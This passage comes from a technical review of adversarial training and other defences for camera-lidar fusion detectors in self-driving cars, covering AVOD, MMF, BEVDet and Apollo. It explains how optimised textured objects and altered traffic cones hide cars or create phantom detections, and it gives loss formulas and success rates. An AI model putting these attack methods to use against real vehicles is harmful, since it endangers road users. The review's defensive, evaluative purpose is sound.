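| YOLOv4, late fusion | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| AVOD | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.653 | 0.699 | 0.672 | 0.713 |

Eleven pairs of detectors in the table differ only in whether the training attack covered the whole input or just the cars. The car-box version scored higher in all eleven, by 0.014 to 0.046. Chance variation between training runs could explain any one of these differences, but it is unlikely to explain all eleven going in the same direction.

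Joint training on car-box perturbations preserved the most clean accuracy in all three fusion detectors, with losses of 0.032 for early fusion, 0.022 for late fusion and 0.031 for AVOD. These losses are only 0.004 to 0.006 smaller than those from image training in car boxes, a difference too small to show a real advantage. The results do suggest that perturbing the second sensor as well reduces clean accuracy little, if at all.

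Adding lidar to a 2D detector improved clean accuracy only modestly, and adversarial training usually lowered it by more. A camera-only YOLOv4 without adversarial training scored 0.441. After adversarial training, none of the late-fusion detectors reached that score, and only one early-fusion detector exceeded it. The fusion detectors lost less accuracy than the camera-only one, whose score fell by 0.095 after whole-image training, compared with 0.067 for early fusion and 0.047 for late fusion.

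Clean mAP fell much more on Waymo than on KITTI. Whole-image training cut early fusion's clean mAP by 45% on Waymo, from 0.361 to 0.200, and by 14% on KITTI. Lidar training reduced clean mAP less. On Waymo, early fusion scored 0.301 and late fusion 0.295 after whole-lidar training, and they scored 0.338 and 0.331 after car-box lidar training. Wang and colleagues started the KITTI detectors from weights trained on Waymo, but trained the Waymo detectors from scratch. A better starting point may have limited the loss on KITTI, as it did for Faster R-CNN, but the datasets also differ in their scenes and labels.

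Adversarial training has reduced clean accuracy more in camera-only detectors than in fusion detectors, but it has also improved their robustness more. Zhang and Wang trained SSD, a one-stage image detector, with a perturbation budget of 8 levels. Its clean mAP fell from 72.1 to 48.0, but its mAP rose from 1.5 to 29.1 under an attack on the classification loss and from 0.0 to 31.9 under an attack on the box-regression loss. The fusion detectors were more robust to begin with, so they had less to gain. Still, many of the YOLO fusion detectors lost both clean accuracy and robustness, so their results do not fit the usual defence of adversarial training, that it trades some clean accuracy for much more robustness.

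Wang and colleagues also tried training the early-fusion detector on perturbations generated for the camera-only detector. This avoids attacking the fusion detector at every training step, but it sharply reduced accuracy on clean data.

### AVOD, the 3D case

AVOD is the only 3D detector in the study, and some of its results differ from those of the YOLO versions. Both of its branches were very vulnerable, the lidar branch more so, even though the YOLO detectors had mostly withstood lidar attacks. Wang and colleagues think this may be because AVOD's bird's-eye-view input preserves point shifts that a depth map partly smooths out. Ku and colleagues had reported that AVOD coped well with noisy lidar data and poor light when they drove it through snow and darkness, but natural noise, unlike an attack, is not aimed at the detector's weak points.

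Single-sensor training worked slightly better on AVOD than in the YOLO experiments. Training on only image or only lidar attacks made AVOD a little more robust to attacks on that sensor, but still weakened the other sensor's branch. This cross-sensor harm appeared in all three fusion detectors.

AVOD's clean accuracy for cars fell from 0.744 to 0.685 after whole-image training and to 0.653 after whole-lidar training, its largest drop despite the halved lidar budget. Restricting the perturbations to cars raised these scores to 0.709 and 0.699, which halved the drop from lidar training. AVOD depends on lidar points for accurate distances, so training on displaced points could plausibly make its 3D boxes less precise.

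Joint training on image and lidar perturbations made AVOD's image branch much more robust than lidar training alone did, and left the lidar branch about as robust. It also lost no more clean accuracy, scoring 0.672 with whole-input perturbations and 0.713 with car-box perturbations, against 0.653 and 0.699 for lidar training. Adding image perturbations therefore looks worthwhile for anyone who already plans to train AVOD against lidar attacks.

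The size of the gain depends on the baseline, though. Lidar training had weakened the image branch, so part of the large improvement over lidar training alone comes from undoing that harm. It is fairer to measure the total benefit against AVOD with ordinary training, and the contribution of the lidar perturbations against AVOD with image training. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on one sensor is enough to protect that sensor, but that only joint training protects the whole detector.

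AVOD's lidar branch remained its weak point. Joint training hardly changed the branch's robustness, and lidar training had improved it only slightly. Some lidar-only detectors, such as PointPillars, gained far more from similar training, but their training perturbations moved each point by at most 5 centimetres. AVOD's could move a point by up to 15 centimetres along each axis, or 26 centimetres in total distance. Perturbations that large may leave too little of a car's shape to learn from. Training AVOD with a smaller limit on lidar perturbations would show whether the branch can be defended at all, but Wang and colleagues report results for only one limit.

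## Training against a textured object on a car's roof: the MMF detector

An object on a car's roof changes the camera image and the point cloud together, whereas the attacks on AVOD and the YOLO-based detectors perturbed pixels and points separately. Tu and colleagues (2022) trained the 3D detector MMF against one such object with an optimised shape and colours. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 15%, and to 11% when they also added filtering layers to the image branch. Clean AP fell by less than one point. Most of the improvement came from fewer missed cars, while false detections fell much less.

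### How MMF attaches image features to places on the road

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Multi-Sensor Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, built MMF around a bird's-eye-view grid. MMF adds image features to cells across the whole grid before it predicts any boxes, whereas AVOD combines camera and lidar features only inside candidate boxes. On KITTI's test set, MMF scored 76.8 AP for 3D car detection at moderate difficulty, compared with 71.9 for the better of two AVOD versions.

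Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Continuous Fusion for Multi-Sensor 3D Object Detection*, had designed this fusion step for an earlier detector. For each cell of the grid, the program:

1. finds the lidar points nearest to the cell, as seen from above;
2. projects those points into the camera image and reads the image features where they land;
3. feeds each feature into a small network, together with the point's offset from the cell;
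4. adds the network's output to the cell's lidar features.

The amount added to cell i is

$$h_i = \sum_j \mathrm{MLP}\big([\,f_j,\; x_j - x_i\,]\big),$$

where f_j is the image feature found for point j, x_j is the point's position, x_i is the cell's position, and MLP is the small network. In their main experiments, Tu and colleagues used one lidar point per cell.

The lidar points therefore determine where each image feature goes on the grid. The small network receives the distance between the point and the cell, but no information about whether the chosen pixel depicts that point. If the projection is slightly off, a feature from the wrong object is added to the sum in the same way as a correct one.

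Tu and colleagues ran the attack on KITTI and on Xenith, a larger dataset that a fleet of self-driving cars recorded by day in North American cities. For Xenith, they used a faster version of MMF with one fusion step instead of four and no second stage to refine the boxes. They tested the defences only on this version.

### Rendering one object for two sensors

The object sits on the roof, and ray casting produces its lidar points, as in the 2020 lidar-only study by Tu and colleagues. It starts as a rough sphere with 162 corners and 320 triangular faces. The new attack adds colour by giving each face a 5-by-5 grid of colours, so it can adjust 24,000 colour values as well as the 486 corner coordinates.

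The corners may lie up to 0.8 metres from the object's centre along each horizontal axis and 0.5 metres vertically. At full size, the object would be 1.6 metres across, as wide as a small car, and a metre tall.

The program draws the object in the photograph by projecting its faces onto the image, using the camera's known position and optics. An ordinary renderer assigns each pixel to a single face, so moving a corner slightly either changes nothing or changes a pixel abruptly, and the attack gets no useful gradient. Lidar points at the borders between voxels cause the same difficulty. For the image, Tu and colleagues avoided it with SoftRas, a renderer that gives each face a gradual influence on the pixels around it. Gradients can then reach corners that are distant or even hidden behind other faces.

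The program also has to work out what hides what. If a lidar pulse would hit both the object and something already in the scene, the program keeps the nearer point. For the photograph, a separate network uses the image and the sparse lidar points to estimate a distance for every pixel. The program then leaves out any part of the object that should be behind something else. The attack does not target this network.

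The renderer approximates lighting by modelling the sun as a light at infinite distance and omitting shadows, reflections and transparent materials. All the results come from objects simulated in recorded scenes. An object on a real roof would cast a shadow on the car and look different in rain or at dusk, and the optimisation did not account for these effects.

### The losses for missed and false detections

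The attack has two aims, each with its own loss. To hide the car that carries the object, it minimises L_fn, which is almost the same loss as in the lidar-only attack. To create cars that do not exist, it also minimises

$$L_{fp} = \sum_{b \in B_0} \log(1 - s_b),$$

where s_b is the confidence of box b and B₀ contains the predicted boxes that overlap no real object. This quantity falls as their confidence rises, so the attack promotes any box in an empty place. The full objective is

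$$\min_{M}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{fn} + \lambda_{fp} L_{fp} + \lambda_{lap} L_{lap}\big],$$

where M is the object and L_lap is a smoothness penalty, as in the lidar-only attack. Tu and colleagues set λ_fp to 1 and λ_lap to 0.001.

Setting λ_fp = 1 favours missed detections over false ones, at least at the start. Suppose a correct box has an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9. The slope of L_fn with respect to that confidence is the IoU divided by one minus the confidence, 0.8/(1 − 0.9), or 8. For a box in an empty place with a confidence of 0.05, the slope of L_fp has a magnitude of only 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05. Each correct box therefore influences the object nearly eight times as strongly as each false one. When Tu and colleagues raised λ_fp to 10 in a separate test, the attack caused more false detections but lost most of its missed ones. They kept λ_fp at 1 because they consider missed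 cars far more dangerous than false detections.

The expectation E averages over all the vehicles used for optimisation. KITTI contains 12,284 vehicles and Xenith contains 77,818, and the attack produces one object for all the vehicles in each dataset. Wang and colleagues instead calculated new changes to pixels and points for every frame. A shared object cannot be tailored to a particular scene, but an attacker could build it once without knowing where it will be used.

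### Success rates by targeted sensor

Tu and colleagues optimised separate objects against the lidar branch, the image branch and both together. In the single-branch attacks, both sensors still recorded the object, but the researchers blocked gradients through the other branch. They also tried objects with random shapes and colours, and attacked a lidar-only detector with the 2020 method. The table gives success rates in per cent, as defined in the first section.

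| Detector | Target of the optimisation | KITTI: missed | KITTI: false | KITTI: either | Xenith: missed | Xenith: false | Xenith: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | lidar | 31.85 | 4.84 | 33.23 | 23.80 | 10.70 | 32.60 |
| MMF | none (random object) | 5.68 | 2.01 | 7.64 | 5.06 | 4.15 | 9.17 |
| MMF | lidar branch | 7.99 | 2.36 | 10.11 | 9.52 | 6.21 | 15.33 |
| MMF | image branch | 26.06 | 3.40 | 28.43 | 42.81 | 10.78 | 49.59 |
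| MMF | both branches | 32.76 | 4.38 | 34.68 | 43.15 | 11.77 | 49.76 |

On Xenith, attacking the image branch alone worked as well as attacking both. On KITTI, attacking the lidar branch as well raised the overall rate by about six points, so the object's effect on the point cloud contributed there. An object optimised against the lidar branch alone did only slightly better than a random one on KITTI.

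Part of this gap comes from the set-up. Colour has no effect on the simulated lidar points, so an attack on the lidar branch could adjust only the 486 shape coordinates, while an attack on the image branch could also change all 24,000 colour values. The experiment shows that a painted object can do more damage through the camera than through the lidar, but not that the image branch would be weaker if the attacker had equal freedom in both sensors. In AVOD, the lidar branch was weaker under separate pixel and point perturbations.

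Cars far from the sensors were much easier to hide than nearby ones, as in the lidar-only attacks. Larger objects also worked better. Tu and colleagues varied the size limit from 0.3 to 0.8 metres in every direction, and the extra size mainly raised the number of missed cars.

An attacker without access to a detector's weights could still have some success with an object optimised against a different detector. The object optimised on KITTI succeeded in 16.88% of attacks on the Xenith detector, and the Xenith object succeeded in 18.22% of attacks on the KITTI detector. Both rates are roughly twice those of random objects, although the two detectors differ in design as well as in training data. The Xenith object created false detections on KITTI more often than the object optimised there (6.12% against 4.38%).

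### Did adding the camera make the detector more vulnerable?

Tu and colleagues conclude that image input makes the detector more vulnerable than lidar alone. Their results support this much more strongly on Xenith, where the overall attack success rate rose from 32.60% for the lidar-only detector to 49.76% for MMF, than on KITTI, where it rose from 33.23% to 34.68%. When only the lidar branch was attacked, however, adding the camera cut the rate from 33.23% to 10.11% on KITTI and from 32.60% to 15.33% on Xenith.

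Another test on Xenith gives an idea of how much such numbers vary. Tu and colleagues retrained the detector with different values of K, the number of lidar points that supply image features to each cell, and attacked each version. With K = 0, the detector uses no image features.

| K | Missed (%) | False (%) | Either (%) | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lidar only) | 23.80 | 10.70 | 32.60 | 83.02 |
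| 1 | 43.15 | 11.77 | 49.76 | 84.64 |
| 3 | 25.80 | 13.35 | 37.36 | 84.50 |
| 5 | 36.67 | 7.13 | 41.54 | 84.44 |
| 7 | 59.25 | 7.55 | 62.05 | 84.74 |

The success rate drops, then climbs, with no clear relation to K. Chance differences between training runs or attack runs could explain much of this variation. All four versions with a camera were more vulnerable than the lidar-only one, which supports the general conclusion, but the increase ranged from about 5 to 29 points. The 17-point increase for K = 1 is therefore only a rough estimate of how much vulnerability the camera added.

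Adding the camera improved clean AP modestly, by 1.4 to 1.7 points, and made the detector much more resistant to purely geometric attacks. However, it also introduced a weakness to painted objects. Adversarial training can strengthen the case for the camera if it removes that weakness without losing the gain in clean AP.

### Five object updates for each detector update

To limit the computation needed for training, Tu and colleagues adapted "free" adversarial training, which *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) applied to image classifiers.

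The original method trains on the same batch of images several times in a row to strengthen the perturbation, then carries the perturbation over to the next batch. On CIFAR-10, training with eight repetitions took 785 minutes and gave 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Ordinary adversarial training with seven-step PGD took 5,418 minutes and gave 45.8%. Accuracy on clean images was 86.0% with the original method and 87.3% with ordinary adversarial training.

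Carrying a perturbation over from one batch to the next makes more sense for a roof object than for pixels, because the same object is meant to work on every car. Pixel changes calculated for a photograph of a frog are an arbitrary starting point for a photograph of a lorry.

However, the version for MMF takes about six times as much computation as usual training, not counting the rendering, if each of the five object updates per detector update needs its own pass through the network.

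A more important difference is that the program in the 2020 study restarted from a random mesh every 30 steps, while for MMF, Tu and colleagues describe continuously updating the same object and mention no restarts. The object changes as the detector improves, but only by a small step at a time, so the detector could partly be learning to ignore one slowly changing object rather than adversarial objects in general.

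### Denoising the image features

Tu and colleagues also added a defence to the image branch because it was the weaker one. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) had compared an image classifier's internal features on clean and perturbed photographs. The features responded mainly to the object being classified when the photograph was clean, but also responded strongly in irrelevant areas when it was perturbed. A change too small to notice in the pixels grew from layer to layer until it could overwhelm the true signal.

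Their remedy is a block that smooths the features partway through the network. In the version that worked best, each location receives a weighted average of the features at all locations in the image:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j w(x_i, x_j)\, x_j .$$

Here x_i is the original feature at location i, the weight w is large when two locations have similar features, and C(x) scales the result. Imaging software uses the same operation, called non-local means, to remove grain from photographs. Averaging similar locations weakens disturbances that differ between them and keeps what they have in common. Another layer then mixes the smoothed features, and the block adds the result to the original features so that useful detail can survive.

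The network learns how strongly to smooth while it undergoes adversarial training, when the disturbances are present. With these blocks, Xie and colleagues reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, under a ten-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 levels. The best earlier result was 27.9%. They attribute part of this gain to a better implementation of adversarial training, not to the blocks.

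Tu and colleagues placed such a block after every residual block, the repeating unit of the image branch's feature extractor. Their attack, unlike the one Xie and colleagues had in mind, leaves most of the image alone and changes a small area without any limit on colour. Averaging over the whole image may dilute a disturbance confined to one spot, but it could also spread the object's effect, because it lets every location influence every other. The blocks were therefore not certain to help MMF.

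### What each defence achieved

Besides adversarial training, Tu and colleagues tried compressing the images as JPEGs before detection, a defence from work on image classifiers that takes little compute. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the pixel-level patterns that many attacks depend on. The table below gives all their defence results, for the Xenith detector with objects optimised against both branches. The first three columns are success rates in per cent, and AP requires an IoU of 0.7.

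| Defence | Missed | False | Either | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.15 | 11.77 | 49.76 | 84.64 |
| JPEG compression | 43.19 | 9.45 | 49.60 | 84.52 |
| Adversarial training | 7.83 | 8.29 | 14.97 | 84.16 |
| Adversarial training with denoising | 3.57 | 7.53 | 10.82 | 83.97 |

JPEG compression left the overall success rate unchanged. Tu and colleagues suspect that the object does not depend on fine detail, because it has to work at many distances and angles.

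Adversarial training removed more than four fifths of the missed detections, and denoising halved the rest. With both defences, the object hid 3.57% of cars, fewer than the 5.06% that a random object hid from the undefended detector. The reduction is far larger than the differences between retrained detectors in the test of K, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Clean AP fell by 0.48 points with adversarial training and by 0.67 with both defences. With both, the detector still scored 0.95 points above the lidar-only version, so more than half of the camera's benefit remained. AVOD lost about 3 points on KITTI even with its mildest adversarial training. One likely reason for the difference is that a roof object leaves most of each training scene unchanged, while Wang and colleagues' perturbations changed every pixel and point, either in the whole scene or on the cars. The datasets and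 detectors also differ, so the two drops are only loosely comparable.

The table does not show how much of the improvement comes from optimising the object and how much from training with any object on the roof. In the lidar-only study, training with random meshes gave most of the improvement. Training on random objects with random colours might likewise account for a good part of MMF's drop from 43% to 8%, and would take much less compute, but Tu and colleagues do not report testing it. They also do not report results for denoising without adversarial training, or for a lidar-only detector with the same training on Xenith. The lidar-only result would show whether a defended fusion detector is safer than a defended lidar detector, which matters more in practice than the comparison of undefended ones.

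### Which object tested the defended detectors?

In the lidar-only study, Tu and colleagues optimised a new mesh against each defended detector. They do not say whether they did the same for MMF.

What the 10.82% shows depends on which object was used in the test. If it was a new object optimised against the retrained detector, the detector resisted an attacker who knew its new weights. If the test reused the object optimised against the undefended detector, the figure shows only that an old attack stopped working, and a new one might succeed much more often. Testing with the last object from training would give even weaker evidence, because the detector had just learned to withstand it.

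Their explanation of the JPEG result suggests that they reused the same object, at least in that case. They argue that the object never relied on the detail that compression removes. If they had optimised a new object with compression in place, a simpler explanation would have been that the attack adapted. This is weak evidence, especially for the adversarially trained detectors, where optimising a new object would have been straightforward. Until someone repeats the test with a new object, 10.82% is best read as a lower limit on the detector's vulnerability.

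### Why false detections in the distance remained

With both defences, missed detections fell by 92% but false detections by only 36%, so the share of successful attacks that created a false car rose from about a quarter before training to about 70% afterwards.

Some of the false cars appeared far from the object. Tu and colleagues trace these to the way MMF projects image features into 3D. Suppose a car 15 metres ahead carries the object, and a hedge 60 metres away appears right beside it in the photograph. The error can then arise as follows:

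1. The object produces strong features in the image branch, on its own pixels and slightly beyond them.
2. A lidar pulse passes close to the object and returns from the hedge.
3. The program projects the hedge's lidar point into the image, and it lands a few pixels off, on a spot that the object has affected.
4. The fusion step takes the feature from that spot and adds it to the grid cells near the hedge.
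5. The few lidar points at that distance provide little evidence against it. The image feature dominates the sum, and the detector reports a car at the hedge.

The object and the hedge are next to each other in the image but 45 metres apart on the grid. Tu and colleagues' plots of the projected features show the disturbance spreading away from the camera in a cone, with false car detections inside it.

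They give two reasons why a point can get the wrong feature. One is that each feature depends on an area of the photograph, called its receptive field, that extends well past the feature's own position. The object therefore affects features outside its outline even if the projection is perfect.

The other is timing, because a lidar scans continuously as it turns, while a camera captures the whole image at once. The program projects all the points using the camera's position at one moment, which is slightly wrong for points recorded earlier or later. Suppose the self-driving car is turning at 20 degrees a second and the lidar records a point 25 milliseconds before the photograph. The camera turns half a degree in between, so if the image has 15 pixels per degree, the point lands 7 or 8 pixels from where it should. At 60 metres, half a degree is about half a metre, so a point on the hedge that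 far outside the object's outline can pick up the object's feature.

Adversarial training can make the object's features less extreme, but it does not change which pixel the program assigns to which point. This assignment can also put a real car's features in the wrong place. To suppress the resulting false detections, the network would have to rely more on the lidar wherever the two sensors disagree, losing some of the camera's benefit for distant cars with few lidar points.

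The explanation is convincing for distant false cars but probably does not cover all the false detections in the table. The lidar-only detector has no image features to misplace, yet on Xenith the attack still created false cars in 10.70% of cases, almost as often as with MMF. On KITTI, the lidar-only rate was slightly higher than MMF's. The camera may therefore have changed where false cars appear more than how often they do. Tu and colleagues show examples of distant false cars but do not report how many false detections were distant.

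Some false detections also have little to do with the attack's optimisation. A random object caused them in 4.15% of cases on the undefended detector, perhaps because any new object can push a borderline box over the confidence threshold. If a similar rate applies after training, the extra effect of optimising the object fell by more than half, from 7.6 percentage points to 3.4. Training still helped less here than with missed cars, but more than the raw figures suggest.

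The training attack may be another cause. If Tu and colleagues used the same loss for training as for testing, with λ_fp at 1, the object was optimized mainly to hide cars, and the detector got less training in rejecting false ones. Training with a higher weight might reduce false detections further. In the test, an attacker who cared mainly about phantom cars would also raise λ_fp and could probably exceed 7.53%. A phantom car can be dangerous too, if it makes the vehicle brake hard in traffic.

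Tu and colleagues recommend changing the fusion step to account for 3D geometry, the surroundings and the time at which the lidar recorded each point. Timing is the easiest part to improve. The vehicle's software can estimate how the camera moved between a lidar pulse and the photograph, and project the point from the corrected position. This works for hedges and parked cars, but for other moving vehicles the software would also have to estimate their motion. Wide receptive fields are harder to deal with because image networks need them to recognise cars.

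## Whether the robustness holds against attacks not used in training

Most of the gains reported so far come from tests that use the same kind of attack as in training, but an attacker could use a different kind. The few experiments that test detectors on a kind of attack they weren't trained on suggest that robustness carries over poorly. These experiments are limited, and the clearest one used a camera-only detector.

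### A detector trained on pixel changes meets a painted object

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, ran this test on BEVDet, which detects objects in 3D from six cameras without lidar. Their attack places an object beside a car rather than on it, 10 centimetres from the right rear corner. The object starts as a grey cylinder 2 metres tall and 60 centimetres across. The optimiser can repaint it and move each vertex of its mesh by up to 10 centimetres. It searches for a single object that lowers the detector's confidence where cars stand, pushes the predicted boxes off the cars, and makes the bird's-eye-view features as different as possible from those of the undisturbed scene. Where a nearer car would hide part of the object, the program cuts that part out of the image.

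As a defence, Li and colleagues trained an already trained BEVDet for two more epochs, with PGD examples replacing 10% of its training data. They made each example in 20 steps of one intensity level, changing no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. They then tested the detector with the object they had optimised against the original BEVDet.

| | Ordinary BEVDet | Fine-tuned BEVDet |
|---|---|---|
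| mAP, no object | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| mAP, grey cylinder | 0.275 | 0.251 |
| mAP, adversarial object | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Attack success at an IoU of 0.3 | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| Attack success at an IoU of 0.5 | 51.5% | 38.0% |

The attack's success rate is the relative drop in the number of vehicles detected when the adversarial object replaces the grey cylinder. Fine-tuning reduced this rate by about a quarter. It also raised mAP under attack by 0.017, but lowered mAP on clean scenes by more, 0.025.

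Pixel training helped less than might be expected, given that the object works almost entirely through its colours. In a test without the occlusion step, repainting the cylinder lowered the undefended detector's mAP from 0.263 to 0.136, while reshaping it lowered mAP only to 0.252. But the training attack spread faint changes over whole images, while the object makes large changes in a small area. The result suggests that training on one kind of change does not necessarily protect against the other.

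The BEVDet result doesn't show that adversarial training fails against objects. Only a tenth of the training data was perturbed, and Li and colleagues seem to have computed the perturbed images once, before fine-tuning. If so, the attack never adapted to the detector's changing weights, as the inner maximum in the training objective requires. They also don't report the fine-tuned detector's score under PGD, so BEVDet may have learned a resistance to pixel changes that doesn't help against the object, or it may have learned very little in two epochs. The defended MMF detector, which was trained directly on textured objects, improved far more.

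### An old attack on new weights

Li and colleagues did not optimise a new object against the fine-tuned detector, so 38.0% is only a lower limit on its vulnerability to objects of this kind. The true figure could be much higher. Li and colleagues also swapped objects between undefended detectors, including BEVDet4D, a version of BEVDet that uses several frames, and BEVFormer, which builds its bird's-eye view with a transformer. These figures are again without the occlusion step:

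| Detector under attack | Object optimised on | mAP, grey cylinder | mAP, adversarial object | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | BEVFormer | 0.340 | 0.165 | 51% |
| BEVFormer | BEVDet | 0.340 | 0.283 | 17% |
| BEVDet | BEVDet | 0.263 | 0.130 | 51% |
| BEVDet | BEVDet4D | 0.263 | 0.142 | 46% |
| BEVDet | BEVFormer | 0.263 | 0.186 | 29% |
| BEVDet, fine-tuned | BEVDet | 0.237 | 0.147 | 38% |

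Testing BEVFormer only with the adversarial object made for BEVDet would have shown a third of the true damage. The underestimate is probably smaller for the fine-tuned BEVDet, because its training started from BEVDet's weights.

The table also casts doubt on the gain from fine-tuning. Undefended BEVDet lost 51% to its own object, but 46% to BEVDet4D's and 29% to BEVFormer's. An attack tailored to one set of weights tends to weaken on any other, so some of the drop from 51% to 38% might have appeared after two more epochs on clean images, which would have been a useful control. Optimising a new object against the fine-tuned model would have been a better test, and it was feasible, since the original took 14.1 hours on eight GPUs.

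### Why one attack step can miss a weakness

Testing with an attack not used in training can also underestimate a detector's weakness if the attack is too crude. FGSM takes a single step in a direction set by the gradient of the loss at the clean input, which works well only if the loss keeps rising in that direction.

Suppose that t is the share of the perturbation budget used in that direction, and that the loss is

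$$L(t) = 1 + 4t(1-t).$$

The slope at t = 0 is 4, so FGSM steps to t = 1, where the loss is 1, the same as on clean data. PGD with steps of 0.25 stops at t = 0.5, where the loss is 2 and the slope is zero. Training on the FGSM example would therefore have no added loss to reduce.

Training can produce a loss surface on which full-size attack steps end at harmless inputs, because this lowers the training loss just as real robustness would. Wong and colleagues found this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in image classifiers. Starting the attack from a random point makes such a surface harder to learn, because the steps then end at many different distances from the clean input.

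PGD can also fail, as it did at the voxel borders of lidar detectors. It may have failed if accuracy does not fall as the attack budget grows, or if an attack computed on another network does more damage than one computed on the target. The lidar detector SECOND showed both signs.

A defence that adds a processing step needs to be tested against attacks that account for that step. Rotating the point cloud, for example, protected PointPillars only until the attack accounted for the rotation.

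### How the fusion studies tested their detectors

The fusion studies meet these standards unevenly:

| Study and detector | Training | Test | New attack on the defended detector? | Another kind of attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghosh, AVOD | random noise | random noise | no attack | only in later work by Park and colleagues |
| Yang and colleagues, 2D detector | PGD on one input | PGD on one input | yes | no |
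| Wang and colleagues, YOLOv4 versions and AVOD | random-start FGSM | PGD | yes | partly |
| Tu and colleagues, MMF | textured roof object | textured roof object | not stated | no |

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing whether robustness carries over to a different kind of attack. They tested their detectors with a stronger attack than they used in training. They also tested detectors trained on whole-input perturbations against perturbations limited to car boxes, and vice versa. But all of these attacks make small changes to pixels or points. Nobody seems to have placed a painted object in front of a fusion detector trained on such changes, or run a pixel attack on the defended MMF.

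AVOD trained with the MaxSSN loss performed well under random noise. But in the only test that moved further from the training conditions, Park and colleagues' optimised image changes fooled it almost as often as they fooled ordinary AVOD.

### Retraining the camera network in a driving system

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked complete driving software, including Baidu's open-source system Apollo. Their method, MSF-ADV, alters the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until neither the camera network nor the lidar network detects it. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but stopped for a normal cone every time.

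Apollo runs its camera and lidar networks separately and merges their results by fixed rules, so the attack succeeds only if both miss the object. Making one network robust would be enough to stop it. Baidu does not release the training data for Apollo's networks, so Cao and colleagues retrained a different camera network, the 2D detector YOLOv3, and paired it with Apollo's lidar network.

At each training step, their program placed a randomly initialised mesh in the image, optimised it with two steps of PGD, and trained YOLOv3 to detect it. For the correct label, it used the boxes that the detector predicted for a normal object rendered in the same place. After more than 900 epochs, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

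Cao and colleagues got better results with a simpler method, mixing adversarial objects into the training data as ordinary examples. The attack success rate fell to 69%, and the detector still found the normal object every time. They suspect that the other method's two PGD steps were too few to produce effective objects during training. If so, training on strong examples helped more than training on weak ones that were updated as the detector's weights changed. This evidence is preliminary and covers only one object type, a bench. The paper also does not say whether the final attack was generated before or after the retraining.

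### Filters and a change of image network

Cao and colleagues also tried four filters that need no retraining, this time on Apollo's own networks and with a traffic cone. The best, median smoothing, replaces each value with the median of its neighbours. It reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without harming normal detection, but stronger smoothing eventually made the networks miss the normal cone too. Cao and colleagues point out that attackers can get around all four filters by including them in the optimisation, but left testing this to future work.

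Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, tested five filters on DeepInteraction, a fusion detector from 2022, but did no adversarial training. They attacked only the camera, using a patch that covered about a ninth of a car's rear, and left the point cloud intact. DeepInteraction's average confidence in the car fell from 0.658 to 0.110.

The filters were JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, median blurring, added noise, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. With every filter that left normal detection more or less intact, the patch still worked over 70% of the time. Cheng and colleagues think this is because filters mainly disrupt changes too faint to notice, whereas a patch can use any colours. These attacks were not adapted to the filters either, which should have made them easier to stop.

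Changing the detector's design may help more against some patches. Cheng and colleagues put a patch on the road ahead of the car, away from any object. It lowered the mAP of the BEVFusion detector described earlier from 0.886 to 0.553, and that of a different detector with the same name from 0.824 to 0.353. The scores of TransFusion and DeepInteraction hardly changed. Both vulnerable detectors process images with Swin Transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image, while the other two use ResNet, whose filters each cover a small area.

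When Cheng and colleagues retrained the first BEVFusion with ResNet, the image regions most sensitive to attack shrank towards the objects. This suggests that the change is a fairly easy way to protect against patches on the road. It would not stop patches on cars, which fooled every detector they tested.

### Repairing features instead of retraining the detector

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, leave the detector as it is and add a module that repairs its bird's-eye-view features before it predicts any boxes. The module has two parts. A predictor takes the repaired features from the previous frame and the vehicle's own motion, and estimates what the features should be now. A reconstructor then adds whatever in the current, possibly corrupted features agrees with that estimate:

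$$f_t^{rec} = f_t^{pred} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{CrossAttn}\big(f_t^{pred},\, f_t^{corrupt}\big).$$

Here f_t^pred is the prediction, f_t^corrupt is the current observation, and CrossAttn is an attention layer that retrieves the parts of the observation matching the prediction. The gate α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the retrieved information to add. A heavily corrupted frame should get a low α, so that the module relies more on the past.

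During training, the program corrupts the current images with adversarial attacks (FGSM or PGD), fog, excess brightness or lost frames, and trains the module to reproduce the features that the detector would have computed from clean images. The table gives BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as a box's position and size. BEVDiffuser is a rival method that trains detectors to remove noise from their features. The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack searches for a damaging perturbation over 50 to 100 steps.

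| Camera images | BEVFusion | With BEVDiffuser | With RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.9 | 71.9 | 71.7 |
| FGSM | 52.2 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| PGD | 51.1 | 64.9 | 70.7 |
| C&W, not used in training | 45.2 | 60.9 | 70.8 |
| Snow, not used in training | 51.9 | 64.9 | 71.9 |

RESBev has the best reported results of any defence of a recent fusion detector, with almost complete recovery even from an attack it had not trained on, but its scores look too insensitive to the attack. Zhuo and colleagues give results by attack strength only for camera-based models that map vehicles on a grid. When RESBev was added to one of these, LSS, the IoU was 28.6, 28.5 and 28.2 for FGSM budgets of 1, 2 and 4 levels. With SimpleBEV, the IoU rose from 30.8 to 32.4 as the PGD attack grew stronger.

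One likely explanation is that the attacks targeted the original model without its repair module. Zhuo and colleagues don't say which version they attacked. The module consists of ordinary network layers, so an attacker who knew about it could calculate gradients through it. Until someone tries that, the 70.7 under PGD may be better evidence of robustness against attackers who don't know about the module than against those who do.

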